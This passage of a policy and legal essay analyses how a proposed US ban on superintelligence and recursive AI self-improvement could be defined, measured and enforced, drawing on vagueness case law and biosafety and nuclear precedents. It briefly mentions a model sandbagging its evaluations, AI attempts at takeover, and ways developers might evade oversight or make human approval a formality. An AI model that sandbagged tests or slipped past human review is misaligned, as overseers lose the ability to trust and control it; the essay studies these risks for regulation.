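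METR has tried a more direct way of measuring contribution. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. So far, 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each further 1% of speed took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It then asked six AI models to improve an already highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000. At the estimated human cost, that money would buy about four percentage points. The models made only small contributions. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, but this method measures a model's results rather than how many lines of code it writes. It would have to cover far more than one small contest before anyone could infer much about a whole laboratory.

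### Measuring the speed-up

A limit on the speed of improvement would come closer to addressing the worry that capabilities will improve too fast for anyone to keep up. Measuring this means comparing how quickly a developer's models improve with how quickly they would have improved without AI's help. Nobody can observe the second rate, so the company or an outside evaluator has to estimate it while staff numbers, chips and data are also growing.

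Researchers' own estimates don't establish how much AI speeds up their work. Cunningham and colleagues list surveys in which technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI, and Anthropic's engineers reported about 4 times. An earlier study found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers less productive.

Anthropic's own finding implies that the company would have complied in mid-2026 with a legal limit of twofold acceleration attributable to AI. METR's November estimate that the pace had doubled, mostly because of AI, makes this less certain. According to Reason, the comparison was with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

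Both findings can be true. METR's estimate is later, and it concerns tasks with clear goals, on which AI does especially well. It also covers the change in speed from all causes. If speed doubled and AI accounted for 60% of the increase, AI alone would have raised speed to 1.6 times the old rate. Anthropic would then have violated a statute that forbade "a twofold acceleration caused mainly by AI" but not one that forbade "a twofold acceleration attributable to AI".

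A developer could evade a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement by crediting its progress to new chips. It could also delay tests of its strongest models to make its recorded improvement look slower than it was. An evaluator with full access might catch this, but would still have to convince a jury of an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI assistance.

### When a loop sustains itself

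Cunningham and colleagues offer a more principled threshold, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. AI systems reach it when they would be enough to keep accelerating progress in AI capabilities even if the number of human researchers, the amount of training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. This differs from automating research. AI might be able to do all of a laboratory's research at the same cost as people, and progress could still slow down because good ideas get harder to find. Progress could also accelerate while people were still doing part of the work.

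Their basic loop has three steps. Better algorithms allow developers to train a more capable model with the same amount of computing. The more capable model adds to the laboratory's research effort, and the extra effort finds better algorithms. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much survives each step. With steady growth as the starting point, the condition is

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\cdot\varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

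Here *g<sub>A</sub>* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and *g<sub>R</sub>* is the growth rate of research effort, including people, experiments and AI researchers. The two ε (epsilon) terms are elasticities, which give the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. *ε<sub>R,C</sub>* measures how research effort responds to AI capabilities, and *ε<sub>C,A</sub>* measures how capabilities respond to better algorithms.

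Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes the first fraction equal to 1. They measure capabilities with an index from the research organisation Epoch AI, scaled so that *ε<sub>C,A</sub>* is about 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if *ε<sub>R,C</sub>* is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's AI research about 15% more productive.

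The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Claude Code first appeared. Even if Anthropic's engineers became four times as productive over that period, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. A 15% gain per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop was not sustaining itself, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

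They call this calibration very rough, and two experts could reach opposite conclusions from it. The threefold estimate of algorithmic progress comes from 2024, and they also list an estimate of tenfold a year. Putting tenfold into the same formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the requirement from 15% a point to about 7%, and the 9% gain is then enough. That substitution may be unfair, since faster progress probably came with faster growth in research effort, which would push the requirement back up. But an economist testifying for the prosecution could still defend it.

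The companies hold most of the data that could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues found nothing public on how much the companies spend on running AI for research. They also ask for each company's research spending by type and for the share of technical advances that AI produces. A law could require companies to report these figures, but a company that might be prosecuted over them would have a strong incentive to choose definitions that favor it.

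An acceleration can also stop by itself. Suppose training a model takes 100 hours, 50 for each of two processes, and AI makes one of them much faster. Training will still take at least 50 hours until somebody speeds up the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". A statute would need a word like "sustained" to exclude them, as OpenAI's framework does with "several months". But then the offence would be complete only after the acceleration had gone on for months.

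### Counting human decisions

The phrase "without human input" suggests a test that doesn't depend on speed. A law could bar developers from improving their models unless people make certain decisions, such as which experiments to run or whether to train a new model. Inspectors would check approval records and interview the people who signed them. Anthropic would have passed this test in mid-2026 because, by its own account, people supervised even the research that Claude led.

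The obvious way to evade the definition is to employ someone just to click "approve". A reviewer who receives 500 proposals in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, which is too little time to judge them. Review can also become a formality without anyone intending it. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. If the model usually chooses better, reviewers who overrule it will tend to make the research worse, and a sensible manager will ask them to overrule it less often.

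A drafter could answer that the person must have enough time, information and authority to refuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that anyone who claims autonomous self-improvement has to specify how much humans are involved and where, and a statute should specify this too. Human decisions about what a new model is for, and whether it replaces the old one, matter much more than human approval of each change to a program. Even a good rule of this kind would allow a small group of people to direct a dangerously fast programme, as long as they made every important decision.

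### Forbidding unattended training

A statute could instead forbid a specific act, such as letting an AI system start or continue training its successor unless a named person has approved the run and can stop it. The evidence would be the computing cluster's records of when a job started, whose credentials started it and what it produced. An inspector or an employee could point to a particular run. A court could also examine the mental state of the person who gave the system its credentials, rather than what a whole company knew about its rate of progress.

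The statute would need to define "successor" carefully. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If experimental models don't count as successors, an AI system could do most of the work of designing its successor before anyone had to approve anything. If they all count, a person would have to approve thousands of tiny runs, and approval would become a formality again. Without a minimum size or similar limit, the rule would also cover a spam filter that retrains itself every night.

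A developer could try to split one large run into many small ones or issue a blanket approval for a year. It could also call the training fine-tuning, or improve the scaffold without changing the weights. The drafter can address some of these tactics by adding up related runs, requiring approval for each stated purpose and including post-training. Scaffold improvements are harder to cover because they look like ordinary software development.

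Anthropic's published percentages could not show whether it had broken such a rule, because Claude could lead 26% of research without ever starting a training run, or lead 5% and start one unattended. This is mostly an advantage, since a breach would depend on what somebody did on a particular day. A rule about conduct therefore looks like the best of these tests for a criminal offence. It could also require the developer to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, before the run begins. The estimates of share and speed seem better suited to deciding when a regulator should look more closely.

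### What the sponsors' phrases would cover

Casar has not chosen among these tests. When an interviewer asked how a ban on recursive self-improvement alone would work, he pointed to the September bill, according to Reason. The narrower bill may therefore reuse its wording.

In the sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reposted, Casar says the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". If "instead of humans" means that AI does work people used to do, Claude met the description when it began writing most of Anthropic's code. If it means that AI does all the work, Claude was far from meeting it in mid-2026. The word "capacity" complicates both readings, because a model could be capable of replacing every researcher while the company still employed them all. Anthropic could not then defend itself by showing that it had kept its staff.

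The bill's test is whether a system can "automate or greatly accelerate" what it calls "the process" of AI research and development. Anthropic found no sustained doubling, which would have helped it argue that Claude had not "greatly" accelerated the process, although METR's later estimate weakens that defence. Reason notes that "greatly" does not qualify "automate". A prosecutor could therefore say that Claude automated the quarter of the work it led, and Anthropic could reply that a quarter of a process is not "the process". Adding "fully" before "automate" or "any substantial part of" before "the process" would settle the point, but the first would make the law much narrower than the second.

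According to Roll Call's paraphrase, the bill also restricts systems able to modify their own functions. Coding agents that edit their own notes or the software around them arguably do that already, and they are ordinary products. But when Claude works on the program that will train the next Claude, its own weights stay the same, and it changes its successor's functions rather than its own. A strict reading would therefore cover the coding agents but not the cycle of AI systems improving their successors, which is what Casar wants to ban.

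## How precise a criminal law must be

An ambiguous clause, such as "automate or greatly accelerate", causes trouble in any law, and in an American criminal statute it may also make the law invalid. US courts strike down a criminal law as void for vagueness if it is too unclear to give fair notice of what it forbids or to restrain arbitrary enforcement. The doctrine rests on the constitutional rule that the government may not take away anyone's liberty without due process of law.

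The standard statement of how precise a criminal law must be comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983). California made it a crime for people who loitered or wandered on the streets to refuse to identify themselves and account for their presence when a police officer asked. A state court had interpreted this to require "credible and reliable" identification. Police detained or arrested Edward Lawson under the law about 15 times in less than two years. The Court struck down the law because it had no standard for what was credible and reliable, so each officer could decide.

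The U.S. Supreme Court treated the danger of arbitrary enforcement as more important than the lack of notice. That emphasis matters for AI because OpenAI and Google can hire as many lawyers as they need to work out what a statute means, but they could still face arbitrary enforcement. If the definition permits either comparison, an attorney general could compare one company's model with typical adults and an equally able rival's model with Nobel laureates, and conclude that only the first company has committed a crime.

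### Businesses, prison and intent

Courts tolerate more vagueness in some laws than in others, depending on the setting. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), an Illinois village required shops to get a licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop that sold pipes and rolling papers sued before the village had enforced the ordinance against it, and lost.

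The Court allowed economic regulation to be less precise because businesses plan ahead, can be expected to read the relevant law, and can often ask a regulator what it means. It also tolerated more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in those with criminal ones, because the consequences are milder. A requirement that the defendant intended or knew something can make up for some vagueness, particularly by improving notice, because people are less likely to break such a law by accident. But the Court required laws that threaten constitutional rights, such as free speech, to be more precise.

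A frontier AI laboratory is a business that plans ahead, but a 20-year sentence is far more severe than a licensing fine. Developers might also claim First Amendment protection. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. Extending that protection to model weights would be harder, because nobody reads weights to learn what their author thinks.

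### Real facts and imagined cases

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause of the Armed Career Criminal Act. The Act sets a 15-year minimum sentence for people who illegally possess a gun after three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug crimes. The clause counted as violent any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". To apply it, judges had to imagine the "ordinary case" of the defendant's earlier crime and estimate how dangerous that was. They could not consider what the defendant had done.

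Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, saw no reliable way to decide what an ordinary case looks like, and the clause left unclear how much risk was enough. Either uncertainty might have been tolerable alone, but together they made the clause void. He distinguished it from the many laws under which a jury decides whether a defendant's real conduct created a "substantial risk", and he did not doubt that those laws were constitutional.

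*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) applied the same reasoning to a definition the government was using to deport an immigrant with two burglary convictions. The definition covered any crime that "by its nature" involves a substantial risk of force. The wording was slightly more precise than in *Johnson*, but judges still had to imagine a typical burglary, and the Court held the definition void.

A trial over superintelligence would concern a real model that experts could run and examine, which is a considerable advantage over the clause in *Johnson*. But some of the questions would still be about imagined events, such as how a government would respond if the model tried to take over.

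### Drugs, bump stocks and gun kits

Chemists can alter a banned drug faster than Congress can ban the new version, a problem AI legislators would recognise. Federal law therefore also covers analogues, which are drugs with a chemical structure "substantially similar" to a banned drug's that either have similar effects or are presented by the seller as having them. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a man who had sold "bath salts" argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew they were illegal analogues.

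The Supreme Court held that prosecutors could prove knowledge by showing that the seller knew the product was some kind of controlled substance, even if he did not know which. They could instead show that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he did not know that the law covered it. The Court added that a knowledge requirement eases concerns about vagueness.

At least one court, however, has found "substantially similar" too vague. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado rejected the phrase as applied to a drug called AET because chemists could not agree on a method for judging similarity. Appeals courts have generally upheld the law since then. Still, a ban on superintelligence could face the same objection, since AI researchers also disagree about methods, including which harness gives a model's true score.

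A legal definition can be so exact that it leaves out things with nearly the same effect, as in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024). Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock lets a semi-automatic rifle slide back and forth against the shooter's finger, so it fires nearly as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used bump stocks in the 2017 Las Vegas massacre, the federal firearms agency (ATF) reversed its earlier view and classed them as machine guns. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the trigger still moves once for every shot.

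Congress had defined machine guns by their mechanism, so a device that produced much the same result by another mechanism fell outside the definition. A ban on AI that "modifies its own weights" would have the same weakness, since a laboratory could have the model train a copy of itself instead. Defining the banned AI by what it can do avoids this loophole, which is an argument for capability prohibitions despite their vagueness.

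The gun law in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) is the closest match to the AI bills' language about modification. It covers weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire a shot. Companies had been selling kits of unfinished parts, which buyers assembled at home into guns without serial numbers. ATF issued a rule in 2022 that treated such kits as firearms, and the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2. Justice Gorsuch described how someone who had never seen one of these kits before turned it into a working gun in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube.

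The challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, so the Court needed only to find it valid for some kits, and it left the harder kits for later. Lower courts had already decided a few hard cases under the similar phrase "readily restored" in the machine-gun law. One appeals court applied it to a gun that needed about eight hours of work in a properly equipped machine shop. Another court refused to apply it to guns that needed a master gunsmith and $65,000 worth of equipment.

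### "Can easily be modified"

Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" superintelligent capabilities. *VanDerStok* suggests that a court would not reject such a phrase just because ease is a matter of degree. ATF's rule lists factors for interpreting "readily", such as time, expertise, equipment, expense and the availability of parts, and a court could apply the same factors to an AI model.

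The answers would depend heavily on who modified the model. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a model that cost $500 million to train would typically cost less than $5 million, an amount a large laboratory could easily afford but a hobbyist could not. The gun cases have a natural reference point, an ordinary buyer with ordinary tools, but a drafter would have to choose one for AI.

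A model can also become easier to modify over time. A gun kit takes about as long to assemble a year after its sale as on the day itself, but someone may publish a new scaffold or training method that greatly improves an old model, as Strands Agents claims to have done for Claude Opus 5. A developer can't have fair notice of a technique that nobody has invented yet.

It is also much easier to tell when somebody has finished converting a gun kit, because the test is whether the gun fires. With AI, "easily" describes how a system could reach human performance across most domains, which is itself an uncertain standard. The Court in *Johnson* was troubled by this kind of combined uncertainty.

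A better clause would cover modifications that a competent engineer could make within, say, 30 days and for less than $100,000, using techniques that were public or known to the developer when it released the model. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but people could apply them, and a developer could use them to estimate its legal risk before release. However, new techniques could later make the model dangerous without making its release a crime.

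### The case that a superintelligence ban is void

A developer on trial for creating superintelligence could argue as follows:

1. A law that can send people to prison for 20 years has to satisfy the strict version of the vagueness doctrine.
2. The definition requires a comparison with humans but leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions.
3. No accepted scientific test or government rule fills those gaps.
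4. Developers therefore cannot tell what is illegal, and prosecutors can choose whom to charge.

The strict standard would very probably apply. Sanders and Casar compare the bill's prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and a court could hardly treat such a law as ordinary business regulation. But the companies' expertise would still weaken any claim that the law didn't give them fair notice.

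The objection about the missing comparison is also strong. Jurors don't know from their own lives how well people perform across all domains of thought. Government lawyers could reply that juries often compare defendants with imaginary people, such as the "reasonable person" in negligence cases, but jurors do know roughly how a reasonable person behaves. The bill may also let a prosecutor count tasks instead of domains. The press release of 23 September mentions only domains, but *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's definition as covering "most domains or tasks". No complete list of human tasks exists, so nobody can say what more than half of them would be.

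Raus (2026) goes further in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, arguing that no technical, scientific or legal definition establishes when a model has become superintelligent. But Congress can write its own definition without waiting for scientists to agree on one. Raus himself defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses the smartest humans alive, which is clearer than the bill's definition because it at least identifies the humans. The developer's better argument is that the bill's definition cannot be applied without choices that Congress failed to make.

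A vagueness challenge would be much stronger for the developer of a borderline model than for the developer of an extreme one. If a system outperformed the best specialist in every field, its developer would have trouble claiming confusion, because courts generally don't let people whose conduct a law clearly covers complain that it is vague for others. *Johnson* limits how far this rule helps the government, because the Court rejected the idea that a few clear cases are enough to save a vague law. The developer of a model like GPT-6 Astra, which is a superintelligence on some readings and nowhere near it on others, would have a good chance of winning.

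The ban on precursor traits is weaker where it covers characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, because that phrase sets no level of probability. Even the clause in *Johnson* required a "serious" risk. If prosecutors could rely on the general phrase alone, a court would probably strike it but might keep the six listed traits.

Some of those traits are fairly clear but extremely broad. With deception on the list, for example, prosecutors could choose to prosecute nearly any developer. The U.S. Supreme Court objected to that kind of power in *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), when it struck down a vagrancy ordinance that criminalized normally innocent activities and let the police choose whom to arrest.

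### How the government could defend it

The government could first cite *Nash v. United States* (1913), in which the Supreme Court upheld the criminal penalties in the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute. Justice Holmes wrote that a man's fate often depends on correctly estimating some matter of degree. The Act forbids every "restraint of trade", a term hardly more precise than "superintelligence", and executives have gone to prison under it for more than a century.

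The comparison is good but not perfect. Judges had been deciding disputes about restraint of trade long before Congress wrote the Sherman Act, but no court has ever decided a case about superintelligence. Prosecutors also mostly reserve criminal charges under the Act for obvious violations such as price-fixing. But only a few companies are anywhere near building superintelligence, and they employ many of the people best qualified to judge how close they are. They would have less reason than a street vendor or a small shop to complain that the law surprised them.

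Courts also prefer to narrow a vague law rather than strike it down. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court took a fraud statute that protected the public's right to "honest services" and limited it to bribes and kickbacks, which everyone agreed Congress had meant to cover. A judge could similarly read the superintelligence ban as covering only systems that outperform the best specialists in nearly every field.

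This seems the most likely outcome for the cognitive test, and it might disappoint the sponsors almost as much as defeat. The ban would remain valid, but it would cover no existing system and would apply only to models far beyond Astra. If the sponsors want a lower threshold, they need to write the comparison into the law themselves.

It is harder to predict how a court would rule on the disempowerment test. A prosecutor could argue that it applies a qualitative standard to a real system, as *Johnson* allows. The defence would argue that jurors have to imagine an attempted takeover, guess how it would go, and decide how likely success has to be. A court might accept the test if the evidence concerned specified abilities, such as keeping control of a power grid. Without such evidence, the test would be a lot like the imagined "ordinary case" inquiry in *Johnson*.

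### When the developer did not know

*Staples v. United States* (1994) concerned a man whose rifle could fire automatically. He said it had never done so while he had it and that he didn't know it could. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that made it a machine gun, even though the statute did not mention a mental state. The Court was unwilling to assume Congress meant to imprison people for up to ten years over a fact they did not know.

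If the law required knowledge, a developer whose model has abilities nobody has yet elicited would have the same defence as Staples. The Sanders–Casar bill requires only recklessness, which the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, defines as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Someone who should have noticed the risk but never did is negligent rather than reckless. Few leaders of frontier laboratories could claim they never noticed it, since their companies publish policies about these dangers.

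The law does not put a number on "substantial". Suppose a company's forecasters estimate a 5% chance that each large training run will produce a prohibited model. A manager could reasonably describe 5% as small. But over 20 independent runs, the chance of producing at least one such model would be

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or about 64%. A jury would judge the run in the indictment, not the whole programme, so every manager could point to the 5%. Prosecutors would answer that a small chance can be substantial when the possible harm is human extinction. I would expect many jurors to agree, but a statute could avoid the argument by specifying which warning signs require a developer to stop.

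The parties would also dispute whether the risk was "unjustifiable". A defendant could point to the medical research that a better model might have made possible. Congress would have decided that the benefits of superintelligence do not justify creating it, but not how much risk of creating it by accident is acceptable when building a legal model.

Requiring recklessness makes the ban fairer to developers who are surprised by what a model can do. It does much less for those who know what the model can do but disagree with prosecutors about whether it meets the definition of superintelligence. *McFadden* allows the conviction of a seller who knows a drug's features but not its legal status. By the same logic, an executive who had seen all of Astra's scores could be guilty despite sincerely believing that they fell short of the definition, because the mistake would be about the law, which is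 rarely a defence.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) uses recklessness in a way that is easier to apply. It would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. After a disaster, a court would ask what the developer had known about the risk beforehand. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, jurors might have to decide whether someone had disregarded the risk of a capability when the capability itself was in dispute.

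### Letting an agency fill in the definition

Congress can let officials fill in some details of a criminal law. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add drugs to the list of banned ones, with criminal penalties for making them. Congress had set the standard and the procedure, and an official applied them to each drug. Congress could similarly authorise the Department of Artificial Intelligence to specify which tests, scores and human comparison groups identify a superintelligence.

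The specification has to be public and legally binding. In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police disperse groups containing a suspected gang member if they remained in one place "with no apparent purpose". The Court held the ordinance void because it covered a great deal of harmless behaviour and the city had failed to set minimal guidelines for enforcement. The police department had limited enforcement to certain areas but did not disclose which. A confidential Justice Department policy on which AI models to prosecute would not help a vague statute much either.

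The drafter's choice of words has mattered more since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). That decision ended Chevron deference, the 40-year practice of courts accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves which interpretation is best, though they may still find an agency's expertise persuasive. But if Congress expressly gives an agency the power to define a term, judges check whether the agency stayed within that power and reasoned properly, and do not replace its definition with their own.

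This changed criminal law less than it sounds. The Supreme Court had already said in *Abramski v. United States* (2014) that courts, not the government, interpret criminal laws. In *Cargill*, the Court rejected the rule ATF issued after changing its position on bump stocks, and it later upheld ATF's rule on gun kits because it read the statute the same way ATF did.

A bill that only told the department to "issue guidance on superintelligence" would therefore leave a developer exposed to a judge's later reading of the word. A safer bill would define superintelligence as a system that meets tests the department sets by rule, within limits that Congress states. The U.S. Senate's text of S. 2938 takes a modest version of this approach, defining an advanced system by the number of computing operations used to train it and allowing the Secretary of Energy to propose a new definition by rule.

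The Sanders–Casar bill is precise about which systems its temporary pause covers. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which a developer can count. The permanent ban has no comparable threshold, though its consequences are more drastic.

The department could update a rule as testing improves more easily than the legislature could amend a statute. It would need to give notice of each change and some time to comply, because possession is one of the prohibited acts and a change could make it a crime to keep weights that had been legal. But if the department published the tests, a developer would learn exactly which score to stay below and might train a model to do so.

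### When the experts disagree

A judge would decide whether the definition was too vague, and a jury would decide whether a particular model met it, relying almost entirely on experts. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a federal judge must first check that an expert's method is reliable. The judge can ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it gives wrong answers, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether they generally accept it.

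Suppose the prosecution's expert cites Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score with the Provider Adapter, and the defence's expert cites its much lower score with the standard harness. A judge would probably admit both, because ARC Prize documented both tests and neither method is fake. The jurors would then have to choose a harness, which means deciding what the law forbids, and a different jury could choose differently. More testimony would not help them, because the experts might agree on every measurement.

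Other disputes would concern facts, such as whether the testers had elicited the model's full ability or it had been sandbagging. Juries routinely decide questions like these. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so if good experts are evenly divided, the jury ought to acquit. The disagreement often won't be evenly balanced, though, because a developer may have far more data about its own model than the government does.

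A judge might keep evidence about disempowerment from the jury. No AI system has overthrown a government, so nobody knows how often a simulation of such an event predicts the result correctly. If the judge excluded the simulation as unreliable, the prosecution might fail even with a clear enough definition.

Experts could also help prosecutors prove the required mental state, though federal rules forbid an expert in a criminal trial from saying whether the defendant had it. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed an agent to testify that most people who drive drugs across the border know they are carrying them. By analogy, an expert might be able to testify that most laboratory leaders would recognise certain test results as a warning of dangerous capabilities, but not that the defendant did.

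A new department's certification that a model was superintelligent could not replace a jury's finding, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Gaudin* (1995) that a jury has to decide every element of a crime. The department could set the test harness, the comparison group and the passing score in advance. The jury would still decide whether the model reached that score, but not what the score should have been.

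### Legal certainty in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights also requires criminal laws to be clear enough for people to foresee what they forbid. The European Court of Human Rights applied this requirement in *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the case of a supermarket manager convicted in France of illegally selling medicinal products. The products included vitamin C, which French courts had disagreed about classing as a medicine. The European Court found no violation. It accepted that many laws have grey areas at their edges, and it expected people in business to take special care and get legal advice about the risks of what they do.

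An AI company would probably get even less sympathy than a supermarket manager. But the manager's lawyer could have consulted earlier French court decisions about medicines, while there would be no decisions about superintelligence when a ban took effect.

The same Convention would apply to Alex Sobel's bill in Britain, but the remedy would differ from the American one. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, they must interpret an Act in line with the Convention if they can. If they cannot, the higher courts may declare it incompatible, which leaves the law in force until Parliament or ministers change it. A developer could therefore persuade a British court that the definition of superintelligence was too unclear and still be validly convicted.

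## How other laws forbid a result that does not yet exist

Governments have forbidden other things before anyone had made them. Several countries would imprison a doctor who tried to clone a person, though nobody is known to have succeeded. US officials must decide whether to fund an experiment before they know whether it will produce a deadlier virus. The laws on nuclear and chemical weapons also apply long before a weapon is finished. Some of these rules have been much easier to apply than others, largely because of what their drafters chose to name.

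### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two research teams announced that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. One team, in Rotterdam, altered the virus's genes and then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times, which is called serial passage. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts how US officials began to write rules for such work after the studies were published in 2012. Such research is usually called gain-of-function because the pathogen gains a new ability.

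A reviewer of a proposal for such an experiment faces much the same problem as a regulator assessing a planned training run, because the ability in question does not exist yet. Since 2017, US policy has relied on the phrase "reasonably anticipated". The phrase had no official explanation at first, and in 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the health department for not setting a standard.

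The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines a result as reasonably anticipated if people with the relevant scientific expertise would generally expect it "to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". The definition doesn't give a percentage. These experts don't have to be confident that the result will happen, though one they consider technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. The test depends on what informed scientists would expect, so a researcher isn't excused by personally thinking the result unlikely.

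Category 2, the policy's strictest, applied this test at each step. The work had to involve, or be likely enough to create, a pathogen that could probably spread uncontrollably among people and make them seriously ill. It also had to be likely enough to produce a listed outcome, such as making the pathogen more transmissible or better at evading immunity. Reviewers then had to consider whether the resulting pathogen might significantly threaten public health or national security.

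The researcher made the first assessment, a committee at the university checked it, and the funding agency checked the committee's work. For Category 2 research, a panel at the federal department also had to weigh the risks and benefits before the agency could let the work begin. A researcher who unexpectedly got a covered result had to stop and report it.

Reviewers could often check the procedure instead of predicting the result. Texas Tech University lists examples of work outside Category 2, including basic studies in human cells that avoid certain types of serial passage. An expert can tell from the written plan whether an experiment includes those types of passage.

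The choice of baseline is harder to settle. In 2022 a Boston University team put the spike protein of the Omicron variant on the original strain of the Covid virus. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice in one experiment, while Omicron killed none and the original strain killed all of them. The university argued that the team had made the original virus less dangerous, and critics replied that it had made Omicron much more dangerous. Both sides accepted the results but disagreed about which strain to compare the hybrid with. Deciding which humans an AI system has to exceed presents the same difficulty.

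### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order that set out to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order defined this as work that would "seek or achieve" certain outcomes. That definition does not cover an experiment with a harmless aim but a predictable, disastrous result until that result occurs. *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security group, welcomed parts of the order but warned that it threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics.

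The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took more than 14 months. It bars federal funding for work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the work could have serious consequences for society. Including work with a substantial risk closes the gap in the order.

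Research that has only the potential to produce one of these outcomes may still get federal money after an independent board confirms that it isn't in the banned class. The drafters defined "potential" by reusing the 2024 definition of "reasonably anticipated" almost word for word. They did not define "substantial risk", although the difference between the two terms decides whether a project goes to review or loses its funding. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, a legal analysis, calls this distinction "critical" and advises institutions to have defensible procedures for drawing it.

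Lead researchers now have to state in writing whether their project falls into either class. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at their institution examines it. The funding agency then passes it to a single national board, which should normally answer within 90 days. Each year the board may also audit up to 25% of the statements that a project is harmless, so a false statement has at least a 75% chance of escaping a random audit.

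If the work later appears to meet the definition of the banned class, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise an unexpected dangerous result can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

It is too early to say how well this works. The policy takes effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), which also reports that infectious disease experts fear it will weaken preparedness for outbreaks. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 days in another, so some may not finish until January 2027.

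This U.S. government policy is the nearest precedent for judging a capability before the work is done, but it is a condition on grants rather than a criminal law. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would require further legislation. The policy generally exempts purely computational research, so a scientist may still design a novel pathogen with software but may not create it with federal money.

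The Supreme Court tolerates vaguer language in funding rules than in criminal statutes. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), it upheld a requirement that officials consider "general standards of decency" when awarding arts grants, but said that the same terms could raise serious vagueness concerns in a criminal statute. The Court might have similar concerns about "non-trivial likelihood" if a 20-year sentence depended on it.

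### Nuclear weapons

The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to "knowingly participate in the development of" any atomic weapon, as Justia's *Prohibitions governing atomic weapons* (2019) shows. The Act also bans manufacturing, acquiring and possessing one, with an exception for the government's programme. It defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to be a weapon or to help develop one. A person can therefore commit the offence by working on a design, years before there is a device to test.

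Sanders and Casar's bill has a maximum sentence of 20 years, five years less than the minimum for violating the ban on atomic weapons. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2272*, that offence carries 25 years to life. The minimum rises to 30 years if the offender uses such a weapon or threatens to, and the sentence is life if somebody dies. Sanders and Casar are therefore wrong about the main offence when they claim in their summary that the bill's maximum is "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons".

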